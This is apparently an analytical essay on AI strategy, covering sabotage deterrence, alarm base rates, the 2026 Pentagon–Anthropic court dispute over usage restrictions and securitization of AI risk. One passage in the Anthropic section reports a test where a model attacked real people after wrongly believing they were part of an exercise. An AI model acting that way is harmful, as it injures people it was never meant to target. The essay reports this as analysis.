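A simple calculation shows how much errors matter. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an intelligence agency assesses 1,000 AI projects, and 2% of them, or 20, are near the threshold. The agency catches 90% of those, which is 18, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98. The share of its alarms that are true is

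18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 0.16

So about 16% of the alarms are true, even though the agency correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. This happens because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones, as is also the case with false alarms of nuclear attack. The agency also misses two of the dangerous projects.

For half of its alarms to be true, the agency would have to cut the share of harmless projects it flags from 10% to less than 2%. Alternatively, it could run an equally accurate second check on everything it had flagged. About 62% of the remaining alarms would then be true, but the agency would miss roughly two more dangerous projects. The second check would also have to be independent of the first. If a Chinese company bought chips for an ordinary cloud service and analysts mistook this for a race to superintelligence, a second team looking at the same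 purchases might well make the same mistake.

In reality, there are far fewer than 1,000 serious projects, but an agency would assess each of them many times. If it checked 12 laboratories every month with a 10% false-positive rate, it would raise about 14 false alarms a year if none of them was near the threshold. A larger share of alarms would be true if dangerous projects were more common. If 20% of the 1,000 projects were near the threshold, about 69% of the alarms would be true.

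Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but again blame the race rather than MAIM. They want to improve visibility with measures such as verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. They think countries are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. This may be true, but it leaves a dangerous period when the threat is in force and inspections haven't started.

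The inspections may also be very hard to agree on. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look almost the same, and inspectors would have to look closely enough to learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer that leading states and companies agree to make military AI systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware.

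Nuclear history suggests that even a small disagreement about inspections can block an agreement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory every year. They never settled the number, and the treaty they signed that summer still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A similar compromise on AI might limit giant data centres, which satellites can see, but not research on algorithms.

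### RAND's alternative: riding it out

MAIM requires each country's AI projects to remain vulnerable, since rivals can't credibly threaten to sabotage a perfectly protected data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mueller observes that a country can't maximise both protection and vulnerability, and that private companies own most American AI, which makes deliberate vulnerability politically difficult as well as technically awkward.

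Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy of protection in their April RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The strategy draws inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking it. The country would also learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival's lead would matter less. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

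The Rideout strategy is attractive mainly because much of it requires neither an agreement with China nor an accurate estimate of China's progress. A backup data centre is useful against missiles, hackers and floods. It also poses little threat to others, though a suspicious rival could see its construction as preparation for a fight.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned assessment on a blog, raises two objections to the strategy that deserve an answer. The first is that RAND, as the assessment describes it, rejects the idea that spies can tell when a rival is near AGI, yet proposes a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The two tasks differ, since a new weapon needs factories and tests that an algorithm doesn't, but spotting dangerous uses in time is still difficult. The second objection is that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country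 might survive the transition and still be hopelessly behind, with backup data centres protecting an industry that no longer mattered.

Mazarr's own alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, closely resembles the Rideout strategy but puts more weight on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public services to keep working through AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

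Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, which matters because protection against foreign attack does little about a misaligned system at home. Well-protected data centres would also make it harder for another country to intervene if an American company were about to lose control of a superintelligence and the US government failed to act.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

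Several of these disputes are about facts, including whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power and whether an intelligence recursion would take weeks or years. Evidence on these two questions, which are the largest, may arrive too late to be useful. Governments can learn something about the others in advance, for instance by hiring people to attack their own data centres or by comparing analysts' past estimates of companies' progress with company records that later became public.

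Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two governments accept that an alarm has a 16% chance of being true, as in the example above, where there are 98 false alarms for every 18 true ones, or about 5.4 to 1. If we ignore the harm from a justified attack, striking makes sense only when missing a real threat would be more than 5.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A government that considers permanent foreign domination ten times as bad as a mistaken attack would strike, while one that considers it three times as bad would wait.

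The ratio also depends on what happens after a mistaken attack. Waiting looks reckless if the attack would lead only to an angry protest, but if it could start a nuclear war, almost nothing is 5.4 times as bad as that, except perhaps extinction or permanent tyranny. People's views about loss of control therefore affect what they think of MAIM. Someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher that superintelligence would probably kill everyone could accept a considerable risk of war to prevent it, and would find the Rideout strategy far too lax because it doesn't limit the pace of development.

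The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and the other RAND researchers called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that stopping it is self-defence. Miles Brundage, writing in the book by Kreps and colleagues, suggests a middle position in which a coalition could threaten force in extreme cases, but only against a country that had broken well-defined safety standards. That would be easier to justify than one rival acting on its own suspicions, though somebody would still have to write the standards and detect violations.

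Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if China seriously threatened US AI projects, the United States could continue and risk Chinese strikes, or it could seek to avoid both war and defeat by negotiating a deal in which both countries develop AI more slowly. Giving up some AI development would be less harmful than a war with China, but the deal would need the same inspections that make MAIM so hard to run.

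## How governments define acceptable military use: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A deal to slow AI down would have to state what each country may not do. Governments have rarely managed this for military AI. Their official texts call for "responsible", "appropriate" or "lawful" use, but hardly any define misuse. In 2026, a dispute over this issue reached court after the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about whether "lawful" was a sufficient limit.

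### What official texts leave open

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. The Act's preamble explains that member states are responsible for national security, and that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act applies when a police force borrows an army's surveillance system. But the exemption doesn't depend on how dangerous a system is, so a program that ranks job applicants can face stricter EU rules than one that ranks military targets.

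When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement didn't provide for inspections or define human control.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their draft would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. But the talks require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by 2026, and the expert group was due to report to a review conference that November.

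Support is much wider in the General Assembly, whose resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States joined the opponents a year later. A 2023 Pentagon directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs how weapons are designed and reviewed but doesn't ban them, and "appropriate" can mean very little judgement if an attack is fast enough.

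The general laws of war still apply to every weapon. Armed forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous weapon that met these rules would be lawful. A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore rules out atrocities, but it rules out less than it seems to because the technology is new and few laws deal with it specifically.

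### Two restrictions

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon didn't seem to object at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

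That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but wanted to keep its assurances on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum section headed with a call to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI.

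The two sides also fell out over a real military operation abroad, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

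Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

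Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

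### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Section 3252, an older law on defence purchasing, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges under the 2018 law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

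The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but the judges in Washington refused to do the same on 8 April. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

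On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on its contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

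The Pentagon's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests each version before approving it. By the end, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued that Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust by being hostile.

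A week after the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, and the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change a model once it is installed, but this didn't reassure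 the majority, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber" forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage" and so should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

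The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts do seem to disagree about motive. The California court found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Both findings could be right, because the California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, measures that went far beyond changing suppliers.

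On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The designation stands while the request is pending. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

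### Four kinds of control

Much of the argument was about control, but the parties meant different things by it.

| Kind of control | Who relied on it | What the courts made of it |
|---|---|---|
| A commander's control of a weapon | The Pentagon, to reject a supplier's "veto" | Neither court had to decide how much a commander needs |
| A state's control of its supplier | The Pentagon | Broad under the 2018 law (Washington); no power to punish criticism (California) |
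| A company's control over how its model is used | Anthropic, through its contract; the Pentagon, as the thing it feared | Training gives enough control to be a risk (Washington); none over installed models (California) |
| People's control over the machine | Anthropic, to argue that Claude wasn't reliable enough | Mostly background in both rulings |

After the appeals court's decision in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Blanche was addressing who gives the orders, while Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because the machine might not carry them out properly. An officer with complete legal authority over a swarm of drones can still be unable to stop it from attacking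 the wrong people.

The Pentagon's position also has some internal tension. A commander who lets a machine choose its targets gives up some control over the weapon. By demanding "all lawful uses", the Pentagon was partly defending its commanders' right to hand that control to software.

Researchers who worry about loss of control consider the ability to shut a system down a basic safeguard. In court, however, it helped Anthropic that it had no way to shut Claude down. These positions are compatible because the Pentagon can still switch off its own copy. The case shows why it is useful to ask who has control, as Chin and colleagues recommend, and not only whether anyone does.

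The appeals court's reasoning about training is more awkward for safety researchers. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, and the D.C. Circuit lists this training among the company's measures against misuse. Such training is one of the main ways to keep a model from acting against people's intentions, but the majority treated the same ability to shape a model as a source of risk to the military. Every developer trains its models, so the reasoning could in principle apply to all of them. The majority would presumably answer that only Anthropic had given the Pentagon a concrete reason to doubt that its model would work when needed.

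### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not the head of a software company. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another may later refuse to help defend an unpopular ally. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example in a declaration to the court, saying that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their restrictions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. A ship under attack from dozens of drones would not have time to wait for an answer.

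This is a strong argument against relying on Anthropic, but a much weaker one for blacklisting it. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines a sale has no veto if its competitors are willing to sell instead, and Hegseth himself said that Anthropic had many competitors. The Pentagon replied that Claude might still reach its systems through subcontractors, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" rather than examine every possible use. The democratic argument would be more serious if one company's models were far better than everyone else's, because that company's refusal might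 then decide what the military could do.

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer may know better than its customer where a system is unreliable. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the restrictions came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. The company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The summer's test at the UK's AI Security Institute has since supported this argument. Another Anthropic model attacked real people after wrongly concluding that they were part of an exercise, which is about the worst mistake an autonomous weapon could make.

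The Pentagon has its own knowledge of how models perform, because it tests each one on prompts that imitate its real uses, while Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude. A developer's warning about reliability can also become outdated, because a later model may be reliable enough. It would make sense for Anthropic to publish what would change its mind, and for the Pentagon to treat the warning much as an air force treats a manufacturer's limit on a plane's safe speed.

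Concerns about reliability explain the restriction on surveillance less well. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective, and Amodei's deeper, political objection was that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, "all lawful uses" permits surveillance that legislators never considered. The natural remedy is for Congress to update the law, which would bind every supplier and every president. A contract is a poor substitute because the government can avoid its limits by changing suppliers.

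### How far the case is from extinction

The government's legal case was about military readiness and whether it could trust a supplier, while Anthropic's was about free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of two statutes. Neither depended on the risk of human extinction, and an estimate of that risk wouldn't have helped the judges, who had to decide whether officials had the authority to do what they did.

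The court record comes closest to discussing existential risk in an essay that Amodei published in January, which calls for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Such totalitarianism would be an existential risk in Ord's sense only if it were permanent. The California court treated Amodei's public warnings as protected speech, so it did not need to decide whether they were true. Some AI researchers who supported Anthropic mentioned "catastrophic misuse" to explain why experts must be free to debate it.

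The two restrictions are also a poor match for the military dangers that most worry specialists in catastrophic risk, such as bad information reaching nuclear commanders and AI agents carrying out cyberattacks on their own. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Most of these dangers would remain even if Anthropic won the dispute completely.

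The case could still affect those dangers indirectly, through what other companies learn from it. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That would be a structural risk, because a supplier in that position has less reason to tell the Pentagon that a system isn't ready and more reason to hope that nothing goes wrong.

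## Treating AI as a security threat: how political scientists analyse the warnings

When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, officials gained the power to exclude the company from contracts in ways the law wouldn't otherwise have allowed. Political scientists have a theory about what happens when somebody with authority calls something a security threat, and several have applied it to warnings about AI.

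### What securitization theory explains

The Copenhagen School of security studies, whose core members include Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed the theory of securitization. Buzan and Wæver, as quoted in Stritzel (2007), define securitization as a successful speech act that leads a political community to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object" and makes urgent and exceptional measures possible. The referent object is whatever people want to protect, such as a state, a religion or humanity.

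A speech act does something as well as describing something, as when someone makes a promise or names a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of people calling a migrant camp in Calais "the Jungle", which portrayed it as lawless and dangerous. But a speaker can't securitize anything alone. When a minister calls migration an invasion, the theory calls this a securitizing move. The move succeeds if parliament is persuaded and votes for emergency powers.

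The theory doesn't address whether the danger is real. Wæver, quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, wrote that being a security matter is a quality "not of threats but of their handling". A government can declare an emergency over an imaginary danger and treat a real one as routine business. So even a full explanation of why company chiefs warn about extinction, and of what they gain by it, wouldn't show whether AI could cause extinction.

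Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for cases where the referent object is much larger than a state, such as humanity. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* they repeat the theory's explanation of why such cases are rarer. States easily come to see one another as threats, but a speaker who wants to protect everyone has trouble finding an audience, and humanity has no parliament that could vote for emergency powers.

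### The statement of May 2023

The best-known warning about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were warning about their own line of work, whereas a typical securitizing speaker is a general or minister warning about somebody else's weapon. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and professors from Chinese universities also signed the statement, while Meta's leaders did not.

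The referent object was humanity, which the sentence implies only through the word "extinction". It names no enemy and proposes no specific measure. The stated aim in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion". Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release, saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort.

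Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was the most prominent politician to take up the warning. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September, von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament and spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology. She then asked members to finish the AI Act, which they were already working on, and proposed an expert panel like the one on climate change. She also promised to work with companies on voluntary commitments and announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers.

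None of these measures is exceptional, and the last would help companies build more AI. Von der Leyen accepted the description of the danger but did not propose the emergency measures that should have followed, so by the theory's standard the move only partly succeeded.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, see more influence than this. They cite von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's role in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. But Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the Commission might have wanted Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, even if he had not signed the statement. ChatGPT had also put AI on governments' agendas six months before the statement, so it is hard to say what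 the statement added.

Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI escaping human control, and found many bold claims with little support. They want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on who owns AI and how people use it. They are partly questioning whether the warnings are true, which securitization theory leaves open. The papers came from a database search in September 2024, so the review does not cover evidence from the incidents of 2026.

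### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Colombian journal *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. The researchers, who work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, labelled passages using 30 themes, counted the labels and then read the passages in context. They sorted the texts with a scheme other scholars had developed for climate policy.

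| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker describes the problem | A direct danger to survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something to manage and adjust |
| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
| Example | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 | A State Department statement, 2024 |

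The commission's report mentions China 696 times. About 11% of its labels concerned militarization and 3% concerned regulation, compared with about 2% and 20% for Biden's order.

According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, rivalry between states and the habits of defence institutions encourage talk of AI as a threat. Civilian agencies that already have rules and inspectors tend to treat the same worry as a risk they can manage. Scientists are the main source of warnings about danger to humanity as a whole.

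The claim about institutions is plausible, but the comparison hardly tests it, since a national security commission's job is to write about national security. The president's party could also explain the difference, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's. The researchers say they have too few texts to be sure, and an order Trump issued in 2020 mostly fits the risk-based pattern.

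They classify the 2023 statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction and nuclear war and calls for urgent action. This is debatable, since the statement is about "mitigating" a "risk", and they classify statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk-based even though those also warn of existential danger. The main difference is that the scientists at the dialogues described a remedy, an international system of governance. The shorter 2023 statement didn't specify a remedy, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

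Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the consequences depend more on the measures a government takes than on whom it says it is protecting. If the United States made its companies guard their models so that China couldn't copy them, terrorists would find the models harder to steal too. But a government that mainly fears losing to a rival has a reason to hurry. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. That is an exceptional measure, and it would speed up what the signatories of 2023 were worried about.

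Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They warn the United States against provoking China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to treat AI as a long-term risk and eventually as an ordinary political issue. They note that Biden's order required developers to report on their training and tests, which would be unremarkable for an aircraft or a medicine. But they think that having the state register and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. This is a problem for people like Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, because more drastic measures depend more on the language of security threats, which can also start a race.

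### Has security language lowered safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think such language has already done damage. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) begins with the nuclear industry, where engineers had to ask how much risk society would accept before they could show that a reactor was safe enough. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, proposed a limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Under the strictest of four standard levels for safety equipment, a device may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

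Nobody has agreed on figures like these for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have instead set weaker standards of their own. A "safety case", for example, used to be a structured argument that one system was safe enough for one use in one setting. AI companies now use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't try to undermine its developer's safety measures. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on general puzzles can't show that it is fit to help choose targets.

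Khlaaf and Myers West blame this on talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks. They cite the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defence but ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

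They make a good case that AI companies' tests fall short of what engineers expect of a weapon. Their case that security language caused this is weaker, because they neither compare similar systems before and after the language spread nor identify a system that the Pentagon approved but its older standards would have stopped. They also treat the two kinds of language as one, although Vance dismissed safety warnings rather than repeating them. They reply that "safety" became easy to dismiss once people associated it with speculation. That may be true, but Vance could equally have dismissed it because rules cost money.

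In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" supports their argument. But the company's chief executive signed the extinction statement and still held out against autonomous warfare, which complicates it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) extends the same criticism to civilian rules. Once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, a choice among several reasonable policies looks like a yes-or-no question about national survival. Companies also appeal to security. Amazon told the US government that the country's economic and security interests "are best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". This shows that companies find the language useful, but not that it changed any official's mind.

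### A prediction that helps to come true

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, uses "securitisation" a little differently, to mean the transfer of decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the national-security establishment. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, his March 2025 response to the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, argues that the proposal treats this transfer as certain, as many people do, and that this certainty is helping to bring it about.

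Some of those who predict that the security establishment will take charge of AI stand to gain if it does. A leading AI company with secret government work would be hard for a newcomer to displace, and defence contractors would win orders. Safety advocates might get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product. Others who hear the prediction rewrite their proposals to fit it, and money and attention follow, until it comes true. Leicht fears that this shift would be very hard to undo, and that secrecy would keep outside experts and voters from judging the policy.

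He had good evidence that the outcome wasn't inevitable. The Pentagon's AI contracts were tiny by its standards. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the government had little need to take over.

Much has since moved in the direction Leicht feared. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one sign, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that the Department of Energy has called AI "the next Manhattan Project". But private companies still build the leading American models, so the boldest prediction, nationalisation, has not come true.

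It is much harder to show that the predictions caused any of this, because a prediction can come true without causing the outcome. AI models became far better at hacking over the same period, which would have interested defence officials even if nobody had written an essay. Leicht's account would be more convincing if officials' own papers showed them acting on the forecasts before the models could do anything of military value.

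### Can fear help?

In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Pedro Kritski and Virgílio Almeida (2026) defend fear, arguing that governments usually regulate extreme dangers only after people have recognised them. They say that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control, and that pressure from scientists, health organisations and governments led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. Kritski and Almeida hope concern about autonomous weapons will have a similar effect, and note that American and Chinese officials returned to talks about AI in May 2026.

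They want people to fear weapons that operate without effective human oversight. They call the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity a fantasy, so their argument doesn't directly support the 2023 statement.

Warnings about nuclear weapons have a mixed record. The strongest example in their favour is the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, which came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, though negotiations had begun in 1958. The strongest example against them is the Baruch Plan, which failed in 1946 even though eminent scientists had called for international control of atomic energy. In the forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall writes that President Truman was only half persuaded of the danger and that Stalin seems never to have considered such control. By the time most people saw the danger, states had built their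 defences around the bomb and giving it up had become very difficult.

The political scientist Nathan Sears compared atomic energy, biological weapons and AI in a dissertation whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He concluded that attempts to have a danger treated as a security threat to all humanity fail when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger itself, and that the outcome depends mostly on whether the great powers are rivals or agree. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) found that no such attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change.

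This conflicts with Kritski and Almeida less than it seems, because the two sides count different things as success. Arms control reduced the nuclear danger without removing it. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, similarly associates apocalyptic language with favouring risk management and limits on who has the weapons over disarmament and bans. Fear might therefore produce a hotline between Washington and Beijing sooner than a treaty against autonomous weapons, though the hotline would still be worth having.

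The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Kritski and Almeida suggest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that states first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States gave up its own programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. The convention also has no inspectors and, as Ferguson noted, it didn't stop the Soviet programme. Biological weapons can infect the army that releases them, whereas armies find AI useful every day, so fear of AI would have to overcome a much stronger interest in using it.

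### What evidence would settle the question

There would be good reason to think existential language had helped if two rivals accepted a burdensome measure, such as inspections, and their internal papers showed that they did so because of the shared danger. There would be good reason to think it had done harm if the papers showed officials raising budgets or relaxing tests because a warning had convinced them that AI would decide who dominates the world. Researchers could also run a controlled experiment in which they give officials the same facts, described to some as a danger to humanity and to others as a danger of falling behind, and then have them negotiate. Nobody appears to have done this. Such messages have been tested on the public, but a message that alarms voters may not lead governments to sign a treaty.

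The closest thing to an experiment on national-security framing is a set of simulation games about AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states, and reports that heavy state involvement could make them more competitive. This is some reason to worry about the framing, but the games don't isolate the effect of language, because a government also brings money and power into them.

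Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from leading figures in both countries. Experts on each side feared AI systems that escape human control, and both countries had begun some work on international cooperation. This fits the view that shared fear encourages cooperation, but an American commission proposed its new Manhattan Project in the same year, so the correlation could also support the opposite view.

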